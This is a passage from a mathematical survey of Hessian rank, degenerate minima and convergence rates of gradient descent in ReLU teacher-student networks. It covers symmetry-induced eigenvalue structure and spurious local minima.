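Training the output weights matters much more for ReLUs than for sigmoids. Scaling a ReLU's input weights and bias up and its output weight down by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, so the k output weights add k parameters but nothing to the rank. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) proves more generally that in a ReLU network of any depth with all weights trainable, the Hessian at an exact solution is degenerate if any hidden unit has a nonzero weight or bias. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* reports experiments with the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, in which both layers were trainable and the teachers were drawn at random. The Hessian at the teacher's weights always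 had full rank, as one would expect if the error function behaves like the sigmoid, because random teachers almost never meet any of Fukumizu's conditions.

### What full rank guarantees

At an exact solution no Hessian eigenvalue is negative, so full rank means all eigenvalues are positive. The minimum is then isolated, and the loss is strongly convex near it. Gradient descent that starts close enough, with a suitable step size, converges to it exponentially fast. When the targets are perpendicular, there are k! such minima, because the student's neurons can take the teacher's weight vectors in any order.

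The theorem of Safran and colleagues does not say how large the neighbourhood is, because the proof that it exists uses only the continuity of the eigenvalues. For a single neuron, their formula for the Hessian away from the solution gives the answer. If the student's weight vector w makes an angle α with the target v, the smallest eigenvalue is

½ − |v| sin α / (π|w|).

The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive when |w| exceeds (2/π)|v| sin α, where α is the angle between w and v. The largest ball around v on which the loss is convex therefore has a radius of about 0.73|v|.

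With two neurons, the convex neighbourhood of a solution shrinks as the targets approach each other. Swapping the two weight vectors gives another exact solution √2·|v₁ − v₂| away. Halfway between the two solutions, both student neurons equal the average of v₁ and v₂, and the loss is positive. Convexity would require zero loss there, so no convex region contains both solutions. For unit-length targets 10° apart, the convex ball around a solution therefore has a radius below 0.25.

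Zhong and colleagues do give the size of the neighbourhood, as an unspecified polynomial in k, λ and the other quantities in their bound. Their result also holds for a finite number of samples, if that number is at least d times another such polynomial. Their proof of convergence requires new samples at every step and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. To find a starting point inside the neighbourhood, they estimate the target directions from averages of the target output multiplied by products of the input coordinates. In experiments with five neurons and squared ReLUs, the number of samples needed to recover the teacher in all ten trials was roughly proportional to d.

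A minimum can have a full-rank Hessian and still have nonzero loss. For each of several network sizes between 6 and 100 neurons, Safran and colleagues ran gradient descent from 500 random starts on the problem with perpendicular targets. The Hessian had only positive eigenvalues at every minimum they found, whether or not the loss was zero. Arjevani and Field prove that one family of minima with nonzero loss exists for every k of at least 6, with all eigenvalues positive and a loss of about 0.3/k.

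## Training near a minimum where the Hessian is degenerate

Gradient descent converges exponentially near an exact solution with a full-rank Hessian, but most networks lack this guarantee because some weight changes leave their output unchanged. How much a lower rank slows training depends on how the loss behaves along the Hessian's kernel. If the loss is flat in every kernel direction, convergence is still exponential. If the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic function in some kernel direction, convergence can slow to a power law in training time.

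### Minima that form a smooth surface

Suppose the minima near a given point form a smooth surface of dimension k in the space of n weights. The gradient is zero everywhere on the surface, so the Hessian sends every tangent direction to zero, and its rank is at most n − k. If the rank is exactly n − k, the kernel contains only tangent directions, and the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to the surface. This condition is called the Morse–Bott property. The two-weight loss at t = 1 has this property along its valley, where n = 2, k = 1 and the rank is 1.

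*Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) shows that, for functions with continuous second derivatives, this property is equivalent near a minimum to each of three other conditions. Let L* be the loss at the minimum, D the distance to the nearest minimum, and μ a positive constant that may differ between the conditions.

- Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which becomes PL* when L* = 0: |∇L|²/2 ≥ μ(L − L*)
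- Error bound: |∇L| ≥ μD
- Quadratic growth: L − L* ≥ μD²/2

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², which is at least 2μ(L − L*) by the PL condition. The excess loss L − L* therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μτ), where τ is time. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions* (2026) uses the same equivalence to find the exponential rate for a version of gradient descent with momentum.

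### A ReLU network with harmless degeneracy

Jentzen and Riekert (2021) prove in *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method* that a ReLU network can have minima of this kind. Their network has one input x in an interval, H hidden neurons and one output. Its 3H + 1 parameters are an input weight, a bias and an output weight for each neuron, plus an output bias. The target is a continuous function made of H straight pieces, with a change of slope at each breakpoint. The loss is the squared error averaged over the interval.

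In the minima they study, one neuron is on over the whole interval and sets the slope of the first piece. Each of the others switches on at one breakpoint and adds the change in slope there. Fitting the target imposes 2H equations: the starting value, the first slope, and the position and size of each of the H − 1 changes. This leaves H + 1 free dimensions. H of them come from rescaling each neuron's input weight and bias against its output weight, and the last comes from trading the always-on neuron's bias against the output bias. For the target |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, the network has seven parameters and its minima form a three-dimensional surface.

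The rank is at most 2H because the Hessian vanishes along the surface. To show that it is exactly 2H, Jentzen and Riekert compute the determinant of the 2H × 2H block that belongs to the input weights and biases. If the inputs have density 1 on the interval, the determinant is the product over the pieces of

(v_j h_j)⁴/3,

where h_j is the length of piece j and v_j is the output weight of the neuron that provides its slope or change of slope. No factor is zero, so the block is invertible.

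The proof of convergence uses the rank as follows. Let y be a point near the surface, p the nearest minimum and D the distance between them. The vector y − p is perpendicular to the surface. The gradient at y equals the Hessian at p times y − p, up to an error of at most cD² for some constant c. Because the rank is 2H, every perpendicular direction has curvature of at least some σ > 0, so under gradient flow

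dD/dτ ≤ −σD + cD².

Once D is below σ/(2c), the right side is at most −σD/2, and D shrinks exponentially. The weights then travel only a small total distance, so they stay in the region where the estimate holds. If the rank were lower, some perpendicular direction would have no curvature, and the error term cD² could cancel the pull towards the surface.

Jentzen and Riekert conclude that gradient descent with a small enough step size and normally distributed starting weights converges exponentially to zero loss with positive probability. This probability may be tiny, but the probability that at least one run succeeds approaches 1 as the number of independent random starts grows.

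The result also covers networks with more neurons than pieces. Jentzen and Riekert choose minima at which the surplus neurons are off for every input, so their weights have no effect on the loss nearby. But the same network has other minima, at which two neurons switch on at the same breakpoint q. Suppose each provides half of a slope change of 1 there. Moving one breakpoint to q + s and the other to q − s creates a triangular error of height s/2 between them and a loss of s³/6. Since s³ is much smaller than s² when s is small, quadratic growth fails, and so does the PL condition.

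### One ReLU neuron too many

The same thing happens in the teacher-student problem with normally distributed inputs and output weights of 1. For perpendicular targets of length 1, Safran and colleagues prove that at every exact solution each student vector is a nonnegative multiple of one target, and the multiples for each target sum to 1. With one extra neuron, two student vectors can therefore equal αv and (1 − α)v for the same target v and any α between 0 and 1. These solutions form a line segment. Its interior points are differentiable minima, but at each end a student vector is zero and the loss is not smooth.

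The smallest case has one target v of length 1 and two student neurons. When both student vectors equal v/2, the Hessian is the same as for a repeated target, with d eigenvalues equal to 1 and d equal to 0. Here too, one kernel direction is flat, and the loss grows cubically along the d − 1 others, which turn the student vectors away from each other.

The cubic growth comes from a narrow strip of inputs. Let the student vectors be v/2 + se and v/2 − se, where e has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. The output is wrong only when one neuron is on and the other off, which requires |v·x| < 2s|e·x|. The error on this strip is of order s, so its square gives s², and the width of the strip gives another factor of s. For small positive s,

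L ≈ 4s³/(3π).

For an uneven split into αv and (1 − α)v, the same calculation gives s³/(3πα(1 − α)), so the growth is cubic at every interior point of the segment.

Safran and colleagues show that with any number of extra neurons, every neighbourhood of a differentiable minimum contains a point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. In the two-neuron case, such points are easy to find. Let both student vectors equal the same vector w, tilted from v by a small angle β. Let b be perpendicular to w in the plane of w and v, and consider the change (b, −b). Both neurons are on for the same inputs, so the change has no first-order effect on the output and the Gauss-Newton part contributes no curvature. The residual part contributes

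−|v| sin β / (π|w|),

the same term that reduces the smallest eigenvalue for a single neuron. With |w| = |v|/2 and a tilt of 1°, this is −0.011. It reaches zero only when w points exactly along v.

The PL condition also fails near every differentiable minimum. In the two-neuron case, |∇L|²/2 divided by the loss is about 3s/π, which goes to zero with s, so no positive μ satisfies the condition. Safran and colleagues prove that it still fails even if each student vector can move only perpendicular to itself, which rules out motion along the line of minima.

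They also show that the loss curves upward in most directions. Suppose m student neurons share each target, with each student vector equal to v_i/m at the minimum. Move every vector by a small amount perpendicular to itself, let g_i be the sum of the moves in group i, and let g be the sum of all the moves. The curvature along the line back to the minimum is at least

¼(|g|² + (1 − 2/π) Σ|g_i|²),

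minus an error of order ε^2.5, where ε bounds the size of the moves. For independent random moves, |g|² and Σ|g_i|² both equal the total squared length of the moves on average, so the bound is about 0.34 times that length squared. It gives no positive curvature only when the moves within every group cancel.

Near a minimum where the Hessian is degenerate, gradient descent quickly removes the parts of the weights' displacement that lie along directions of positive curvature. The parts along the few directions of zero curvature remain, so the final stage of training takes place mostly in those directions.

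### Cubic growth and the 1/time³ rate

The gradient formula for the two student neurons is exact enough to show this final stage. If the vectors start at v/2 ± se, gradient flow keeps them in this form, and s changes at the rate

ds/dτ = −s·arctan(2s)/π ≈ −2s²/π.

For large τ, this gives s ≈ π/(2τ) and a loss of about π²/(6τ³). With a single student neuron, the Hessian at the solution is half the identity matrix, and the loss falls as e^(−τ). Reducing the loss from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² takes about 14 units of time with one student neuron and about 11,700 with two.

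A common rule for the convergence rate also fails in this example. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* uses a quadratic expansion of the loss to argue that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ sets the long-run rate, with the loss falling as e^(−2λτ). This is correct when the kernel contains only flat directions. For the two student neurons, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 1, so the rule gives e^(−2τ), but the cubic term, which the rule ignores, controls the actual rate.

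Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, prove that the slow rate is typical. They consider one target neuron, any number n ≥ 2 of student neurons and small random starting weights. With high probability, after a short initial period, gradient descent with step size η has a loss of at most a constant times

n⁴|v|²/(ηT)³

after T further steps. For gradient flow, they also prove a lower bound of the form 1/(Γ₁τ + Γ₂)³ for some constants Γ₁ and Γ₂, so no better power of time is possible. With n = 1, the loss falls exponentially.

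The proof divides training into three phases. The student vectors first turn towards v while they are still short. Their sum then grows exponentially fast until it nearly matches v. In the last phase, the remaining error comes mainly from the differences between the students' components perpendicular to v. Xu and Du define Z as the sum of the lengths of these differences. They show that Z decreases at a rate of at most a constant times Z², so Z is at least of order 1/τ. They also show that the loss is at least a constant times Z³.

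If all student vectors start as positive multiples of v, or all start equal, Z is zero and the loss falls exponentially, without the slowdown. Random starting weights almost never satisfy either condition. Equal students are also unstable, because gradient flow separates perpendicular components that point in nearly the same direction. The negative curvature along (b, −b) has the same effect in the two-neuron example.

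The theorem requires the starting weights to have a standard deviation below a constant times n^(−4226)|v|/√d, and n^(−4226) is already about 10⁻¹²⁷² for n = 2. This requirement seems to be a limitation of the proof, because Xu and Du observed the same power of time in simulations with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05.

A low loss also constrains the weights less when the growth is cubic. At a loss of 10⁻⁶, a single student vector of the right length is about 0.1° from the target, while each of the two student vectors v/2 ± se is about 1.5° away.

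### The same growth without extra neurons

A student with as many neurons as the teacher can have the same problem. When the teacher's weights are ±v and ±u, with u and v perpendicular and of length 1, the minimum is isolated, but adding a vector a to both v and −v and subtracting it from both u and −u has no first-order effect on the output. The remaining error is

max(0, |a·x| − |v·x|) + max(0, |a·x| − |u·x|).

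Each term is nonzero only on a strip around one boundary, with width and height both proportional to the length of a. The two strips overlap so little that the product of the terms adds only a fourth-order amount to the loss. The loss is therefore about

2(|a_v|³ + |a_u|³)/(3π),

where a_v and a_u are the parts of a perpendicular to v and to u. They cannot both be zero, so the growth is cubic in every kernel direction. If a is perpendicular to both u and v, gradient flow along this direction reduces the loss as 4π²/(3τ³), to leading order. The extra neuron in Xu and Du's problem is thus one cause of cubic growth among several.

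### The two-weight loss with equal weights

The two-weight loss changes from exponential to slow convergence as its target t goes to zero. Start with a = b = s. Gradient flow keeps the weights equal, and

ds/dτ = −s(s² − t).

For t > 0, the distance to the minimum at s = √t eventually shrinks as e^(−2tτ), and the loss falls as e^(−4tτ). At t = 0, the equation becomes ds/dτ = −s³, which gives s² ≈ 1/(2τ) and a loss of about 1/(8τ²). The table gives the loss when training starts at a = b = 2.

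| Time τ | t = 1 | t = 0.01 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁻²² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

For t = 0.01, the Hessian at the minimum has the same rank as for t = 1, but the loss at τ = 10 is still close to its value for t = 0. The loss starts to decay exponentially only when τ is comparable to 1/(2t) = 50. Similarly, two ReLU targets 10° apart give a full-rank Hessian whose smallest eigenvalue is 0.00014, so exponential decay may not appear until τ is in the thousands.

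The slow rate at t = 0 also requires a balanced start, with |a| = |b|. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so only balanced starts reach the origin. From a = 2 and b = 1, for example, it converges to a = √3 and b = 0, where the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 3, and the loss falls exponentially. Slow convergence is therefore exceptional in the two-weight loss, but with an extra ReLU neuron almost every start leads to it.

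If the loss grows as s^p with distance s from the minimum along the slow direction, with p above 2, gradient flow reduces s at a rate proportional to s^(p−1). The loss then falls with time τ as 1/τ^(p/(p−2)).

| Growth of the loss | Decrease over time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s² | exponential | one ReLU student, one target |
| s³ | 1/τ³ | two ReLU students, one target |
| s⁴ | 1/τ² | ab with target 0 and a = b |
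| s⁶ | 1/τ^1.5 | abc with target 0 and a = b = c |

With smooth activation functions, the loss usually grows quartically instead of cubically. Turning two neurons by s and −s produces an error of order s² over all inputs, instead of an error of order s on a narrow strip, so the loss is of order s⁴. This fits an experiment that Xu and Du cite, in which the loss of student networks with error-function activations fell as 1/T².

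### Slower convergence but no permanent stop

Zhou and colleagues study absolute-value networks in which each student neuron's output weight equals the length of its input weight vector. They prove that, below a certain loss, the length of the gradient is at least a constant times the loss. At low loss, the gradient is therefore zero only at an exact solution, and gradient descent cannot stop permanently anywhere else. The result holds for a teacher with any number of neurons, as long as no two of them have nearly the same direction. The loss threshold depends on the teacher's weights and not on the number of student neurons.

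This bound is weaker than the PL condition, under which the gradient is at least a constant times the square root of the loss. The weaker bound still guarantees that gradient descent reaches any loss ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. For one ReLU target, Xu and Du raise the lower bound on the gradient to a constant times L^(2/3), which gives the 1/T³ rate. Training near these degenerate minima therefore keeps reducing the loss, but more and more slowly.

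### Larger steps and added noise

Part of the slowdown comes from using a fixed step size. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) studies a similar problem, fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions with more components than necessary. In its two-component example, the loss grows quadratically when both means move together and quartically when they move apart. The function x² + y⁴ is a simple model of this loss. When x = 0, a Polyak step, whose size is the excess loss divided by the squared gradient norm, changes y to 3y/4, so repeated steps shrink y geometrically.

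For the two ReLU neurons, the corresponding step would have size about π/(6s) and would reduce s by a third. A step of that size is unstable in the steep directions once s is small. The method for Gaussian mixtures therefore takes several ordinary steps to remove the steep part of the error before each Polyak step. It also needs a lower bound on the minimum loss, which is easy to find in teacher-student problems because the minimum is zero.

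Safran and colleagues analyse added noise instead. After each gradient step, their method adds the same small random vector to every student neuron. They assume that near a minimum w̃ the loss has second derivatives, that its gradient does not change too fast, and that the Hessian H(w) satisfies

(w − w̃)ᵀH(w)(w − w̃) ≥ λ|g|²

for some λ > 0, where g is the sum of all the neurons' displacements from w̃. For the ReLU loss, this inequality follows from a conjecture that they tested numerically but did not prove. Their theorem states that, from a nearby start, the squared distance to w̃ falls below any chosen δ with high probability when the input dimension is large.

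These assumptions are too weak for that conclusion. The function |w₁ + w₂|² satisfies them at w̃ = 0, but the gradient and the noise are the same for both vectors, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. If training starts at w₁ = −w₂ ≠ 0, the loss is already zero, but the weights never get closer to w̃. When the minima form a connected family, a valid guarantee would have to be about the loss or the distance to the nearest minimum. The theorem also requires many steps, since the permitted step size shrinks with δ² and the required number of steps grows as 1/δ⁴, up to a logarithmic factor.

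## Symmetry and eigenvalues at or near zero

Many of the zero eigenvalues in the earlier examples come from symmetries, which are changes of the weights that never alter the loss. Continuous symmetries, such as multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant, produce zero eigenvalues at critical points. Discrete symmetries, such as swapping two neurons, can force several eigenvalues to be equal but do not make any of them zero.

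### Continuous symmetries

Suppose a symmetry moves the weights along a curve that starts at w, and let g(w) be the curve's initial direction. The loss is constant along the curve, so

∇L(w)·g(w) = 0 for every w.

Differentiating this equation with respect to w gives

Hg + (∂g/∂w)ᵀ∇L = 0.

At a critical point ∇L is zero, so Hg = 0. Kühn and Rosenow build their analysis on this identity. If g is the same for all weights, as it is for shifts of the output scores before a softmax, then ∂g/∂w is zero and Hg = 0 everywhere.

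For the two-weight loss, rescaling has g = (a, −b), which is the kernel direction along the valley floor. Rescaling does not move the origin, so g is zero there and the argument gives no information. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1 when t = 1. A continuous symmetry therefore guarantees a zero eigenvalue only at critical points that it moves. With several symmetries, the kernel has at least as many dimensions as there are linearly independent directions g. In a ReLU network with trainable output weights, each hidden neuron with nonzero weights contributes one such direction.

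Rescaling leaves the network's output unchanged, not only the loss, so the output has no first-order change along g. The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian therefore maps g to zero at every point in weight space, and any curvature along g away from critical points comes from the residual part.

### Discrete symmetries

Reordering neurons multiplies the weight vector w by a permutation matrix P. Differentiating L(Pw) = L(w) twice gives

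PᵀH(Pw)P = H(w).

If Pw is a different point from w, this only means that the Hessians at the two points have the same eigenvalues. If Pw = w, H commutes with P, so for every eigenvector e, Pe is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. That eigenvalue occurs at least twice if Pe and e point along different lines.

If a function of three variables stays the same when its variables change places, its Hessian at a point where all three are equal has the same number α in every diagonal entry and the same number β everywhere else. The eigenvalues are α + 2β, along (1, 1, 1), and α − β, which occurs twice, for example along (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Neither is zero unless α = −2β or α = β. With only two variables, the eigenvalues are α + β and α − β. A single swap doesn't force these to be equal, because it sends (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which lies on the same line.

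### Splitting the Hessian into small blocks

The eigenvalues that Arjevani and Field derived for the ReLU teacher-student problem with k perpendicular targets of length 1 come from discrete symmetries of the loss, which stays the same when the neurons or the input coordinates are reordered. Let the number of inputs d equal k, and choose coordinates in which target i is the i-th coordinate vector. The student's weights form a k × k matrix W with one row per neuron, and the reorderings permute its rows and columns. At the teacher's weights, W is the identity matrix, which doesn't change when the same permutation is applied to its rows and columns.

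A small change of the weights is also a k × k matrix, and the Hessian commutes with all k! of these joint permutations. This splits the changes into four groups that the Hessian cannot mix:

- Matrices with equal diagonal entries and equal off-diagonal entries. They have two dimensions and give two eigenvalues.
- Matrices built from k numbers x₁, …, x_k that add up to zero, with x_i on the diagonal, or x_i + x_j or x_i − x_j off the diagonal. They give three eigenvalues, each occurring k − 1 times.
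- Antisymmetric matrices whose rows add up to zero. They give one eigenvalue, which occurs (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 times.
- Symmetric matrices with a zero diagonal whose rows add up to zero. They give one eigenvalue, which occurs k(k − 3)/2 times.

The last two groups give only one eigenvalue each because neither contains a smaller subspace that every permutation preserves. So when k is at least 4, the k² eigenvalues take at most seven distinct values, and the largest matrix left to diagonalize is 3 × 3.

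The block formula for perpendicular targets gives the eigenvalues of the last two groups directly. A diagonal block multiplies a neuron's change by 1/2. The terms I/4 in the other blocks subtract a quarter of the change, because its columns add up to zero. The remaining terms add the transpose divided by 2π. The Hessian therefore sends a matrix A in these groups to

A/4 + Aᵀ/(2π),

so the eigenvalue is 1/4 − 1/(2π) for antisymmetric A and 1/4 + 1/(2π) for symmetric A. Solving the two small matrices for k = 10 gives the other eigenvalues. One of them coincides with 1/4 − 1/(2π), which leaves six distinct values.

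| Eigenvalue at the teacher's weights, k = 10 | Number of times it occurs |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 45 |
| 0.27 | 9 |
| 0.41 | 35 |
| 1.46 | 1 |
| 2.73 | 9 |
| 3.13 | 1 |

As k increases, the three smallest values approach constants (0.09, 0.25 and 0.41), while the other k + 1 eigenvalues grow in proportion to k. With 100 neurons, only 101 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are in the growing group. Each input dimension beyond k adds one eigenvalue of (k + 1)/4 and k − 1 eigenvalues of 1/4. In general, then, d + 1 of the dk eigenvalues grow with k, and the rest stay near small positive constants.

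### Minima with reversed neurons

The same problem has local minima that are not global. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each k up to 20. They found no such minima for k below 6, but for larger k most runs ended in one.

| Neurons k | Runs ending at a bad minimum | Average smallest Hessian eigenvalue there |
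|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.005 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.030 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.038 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.038 |

Gradient descent only reaches points where the gradient is almost zero, so Safran and Shamir needed a proof that a true minimum lies nearby. Suppose the gradient at the endpoint has length at most ε, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is λ, and the third derivative in any direction is at most B nearby. At distance r from the endpoint, the loss is then higher than at the endpoint by at least

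λr²/2 − εr − Br³/6.

If this is positive for some r, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. Safran and Shamir bounded ε, λ and B by computer, using arithmetic with guaranteed precision, and showed that the loss at the minimum is above zero. This proves that bad minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. They also exist when there are more inputs than neurons. In high dimensions they exist for almost all random targets, because random vectors are then nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length.

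At the bad minimum for k = 6, five student neurons nearly match their targets, each with an entry of 0.987 in its own coordinate. The sixth has −0.60 in its own coordinate, so it points away from the remaining target. Each of the five also has an entry of 0.308 along that target. Reordering the five neurons and their coordinates in the same way leaves the weights unchanged, so the minimum keeps part of the symmetry of the teacher's weights.

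Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, describe such minima for larger k by expanding the weights in powers of 1/√k. As k grows, the mismatched neuron approaches −v, where v is its target, and every other neuron gains a component of about (2/k)v. Reversing the neuron changes the output by −v·x. Every other neuron adds about (2/k)v·x when it is on, and about half of them are on for a typical input, so together they cancel most of this change. The remaining error comes from random variation in how many neurons are on and is of order 1/√k, so the loss is of order 1/k. After smaller adjustments to the weights, the loss is about 0.30/k with one reversed neuron, 0.59/k with two and 0.89/k with three.

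With one reversed neuron, the permutations of the other k − 1 neurons are enough to limit the Hessian to 12 distinct eigenvalues, whatever the size of the network. Arjevani and Field find that most of the k² eigenvalues are close to 0.09 or 0.41, as they are at the teacher's weights, and that k + 1 eigenvalues grow in proportion to k.

The symmetry also explains why these minima first appear at k = 6. It leaves only five different entries in the weight matrix, and the equations for them can also be solved when k is not an integer. Arjevani and Field find that the smallest eigenvalue changes sign at k ≈ 5.71, so the critical point is a saddle below this value and a minimum above it. This fits the very small eigenvalue at k = 6. Adding neurons to the student can turn such minima back into saddles.

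When the output weights are also trained, both kinds of symmetry affect the Hessian. For d = k there are d² + d weights. Arjevani and Field find that d + 1 eigenvalues grow with d, and that most of the others are close to 0.09, 0.18, 0.25 or 0.41 and repeat many times. The remaining d eigenvalues are zero up to an error of order d^(−1/2). They are exactly zero by the rescaling argument, with one for each neuron, so the rank is d² for large d.

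### Minima that gradient descent avoids

In another family of bad minima, every student neuron is reversed. As k grows, neuron i approaches −v_i plus 2/k times the sum of all the targets. These vectors are the mirror images of the targets across the line through their sum, so like the targets they are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Their components along the sum again cancel the error on average, but that error is now of order √k instead of 1, so the remainder no longer shrinks with k. The loss tends to 1/2 − 1/π, about 0.18.

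Gradient descent from standard random starts often ends at minima with a few reversed neurons, but it does not seem to reach those where all or nearly all neurons are reversed. Arjevani (2023), in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, calls the unreached minima hidden. Their Hessian eigenvalues agree with those at the reachable minima, including the global ones, up to terms of order d^(−1/2). If eigenvalues alone explain why gradient descent misses the hidden minima, they must do so through differences that vanish as d grows. The starting loss doesn't explain it, because it is at least ten times as high as the loss at either kind of minimum.

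The minima differ most clearly in their loss, which tends to zero at the reachable ones but not at the hidden ones. Their eigenvalues also differ in the next-order terms. The large group near 0.09 is lower by about 1/(π√d) at hidden minima, but only by about 1/(πd) at minima with one reversed neuron. For d = 100, these shifts are 0.032 and 0.003.

These small terms determine which eigenvalue is smallest, and so the direction in which the loss rises most slowly. Arjevani considers the point of lowest loss at each small distance from a minimum. These points form a curve that leaves the minimum along an eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. At a hidden minimum, this eigenvector is an antisymmetric matrix of the kind that has eigenvalue 1/4 − 1/(2π) at the teacher's weights. The curve must therefore single out at least two more coordinates, whereas at a reachable minimum it can single out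 just one.

Arjevani also followed such curves numerically until they met another critical point or branched. For d = 7, the shortest distances were 0.62 and 0.29 from two hidden minima, 0.31 from the minimum with one reversed neuron, and 1.16 from the global minimum. In small networks, these distances distinguish bad minima from global ones, but not hidden minima from reachable ones. The curves' symmetry does distinguish hidden from reachable minima, but nobody has shown that it causes gradient descent to avoid the hidden ones.

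### From a linear network to a ReLU network

ReLU networks have far fewer continuous symmetries than linear networks, which can mix their hidden units freely. Kühn and Rosenow argue that most of the near-zero eigenvalues of a ReLU network are remnants of the linear network's zero eigenvalues. They connect the two networks through the leaky ReLU with slope 1 − ε for negative inputs, which can also be written as

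(1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|.

This splits the network into a linear part and an absolute-value part. At the teacher's weights, the curvature along a direction u is the average squared first-order change in the output. If u is in the kernel of the linear network's Hessian, the linear part does not change to first order and the absolute-value part contributes a change proportional to ε, so the curvature along u is proportional to ε². The Hessian can also change by terms proportional to ε, but these add nothing to the curvature along directions in the kernel.

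Their main example is the network with 20 inputs and 460 weights whose linear version has 60 nonzero eigenvalues. The ReLU version adds a third group of eigenvalues between the large ones and the zeros:

| Eigenvalues | Linear network (ε = 0) | ReLU network (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 63 |
| Small but positive | 0 | 377 |
| Exactly zero | 400 | 20 |

The remaining 20 zero eigenvalues come from rescaling the 20 hidden units, which is still an exact symmetry. The rank therefore jumps from 60 to 440 as soon as ε is above zero, although the eigenvalues change gradually. The three additional large eigenvalues appear because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the gradient of each of the three network outputs has a nonzero average over the inputs, which adds one large eigenvalue per output.

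Kühn and Rosenow also compare the eigenvectors. For each eigenvector of the ReLU network's Hessian, they compute the share of its squared length that lies in the linear network's 400-dimensional kernel. For a random vector, the share would be about 0.87. The share is close to 1 for the small eigenvalues and close to 0 for most of the large ones. This is stronger evidence than a count of small eigenvalues, because it shows that the low-curvature directions are the same in both networks.

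Kühn and Rosenow repeated the comparison on their CIFAR-10 network with 410,880 weights, which has two hidden layers and classifies 53% of test images correctly. Images vary little along some input directions, which also produces small eigenvalues. To separate this effect from symmetry, they rescaled the inputs so that the 100 directions with the most variance all had variance 1 and the others had much less. A linear network with the same weights then has 100 × 9 = 900 strongly curved directions. In the ReLU network, the eigenvectors of the 900 largest eigenvalues lie almost entirely outside the linear network's kernel, except for nine that correspond to the average gradients.

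Computing all 410,880 eigenvectors was not feasible, so Kühn and Rosenow computed the first 5,000. These cover 95% of the 900-dimensional space of strongly curved directions. The remaining 405,880 eigenvectors account for the other 5%, so on average they must lie almost entirely in the linear network's kernel. This result concerns their directions, not their eigenvalues. The number 900 depends on how the inputs were rescaled, and with the original inputs the boundary between the two groups is less sharp.

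The same idea applies when something other than the activation function breaks the symmetry. In a linear convolutional network with a filter of width 11, wrapping the input around at its ends gives 11 continuous symmetries. Without wrapping, these symmetries are only approximate, but the eigenvectors with the 11 smallest eigenvalues still lie almost entirely along the original symmetry directions.

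### Repeated eigenvalues when the weights have no symmetry

In a 2026 paper, Arjevani finds large kernels and repeated eigenvalues at minima where no reordering or rescaling leaves the weights unchanged. One example has d normally distributed inputs, two hidden layers of d ReLU units, and the target Σ max(0, x_i). Without biases, the network matches the target exactly if the first weight matrix is the identity, all output weights are 1, and the second weight matrix W₂ has positive entries and columns that each sum to 1. The first layer then computes max(0, x_i), and the second layer's ReLUs have no effect because their inputs are never negative. Since each column of W₂ sums to 1, the second layer's outputs add up to the target.

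A typical W₂ has no symmetry, so the argument from Pw = w does not apply. The derivative of the network is much more symmetric. If the first weight matrix changes by A, the second by B and the row of output weights by c, the output changes to first order by

the sum of (A_i·x + q_i x_i) over all i with x_i > 0,

where A_i is row i of A, and q_i is the sum of column i of B plus entry i of cW₂. The matrix W₂ affects this formula only through q. Reordering the input coordinates, the rows and columns of A, and the entries of q in the same way leaves the output change the same. It also leaves the distribution of the inputs the same. The curvature, which averages the squared output change over the inputs, therefore has all d! permutation symmetries, although the weights have none. Arjevani calls such a combination of a symmetry of the derivative with a symmetry of the data a composite symmetry.

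The formula also gives the size of the kernel, because it depends only on the sum of A and the diagonal matrix with entries q_i. This sum plays the same role as a weight change in the network with one hidden layer and perpendicular targets. That network's Hessian has full rank d², so the Hessian here also has rank d², with 2d² + d weights. With biases in all three layers, Arjevani finds a kernel of dimension d² + 2d, which is 10,200 out of 20,301 dimensions for d = 100. Rescaling the hidden units accounts for only 200 of the kernel's dimensions.

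If only the first layer's weights change, q is zero, and the curvature is the same as in the network with one hidden layer. For d = 10, this part of the Hessian therefore has the six eigenvalues in the table for the teacher's weights. The eigenvalues of the full Hessian repeat exactly only if the reorderings preserve the measure of length in weight space. With ordinary lengths, W₂ spreads some of the equal eigenvalues into clusters. The kernel does not depend on how lengths are measured.

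The Hessian can also have a large kernel far from any minimum. For the same problem, Arjevani proves that the kernel has dimension at least d(d − 1) at almost every point where the second layer's weights and biases are all positive, even where the gradient is not zero. These zero eigenvalues remain when the residual part of the Hessian is included, but they disappear if the ReLUs are replaced with GELUs, a smooth variant.

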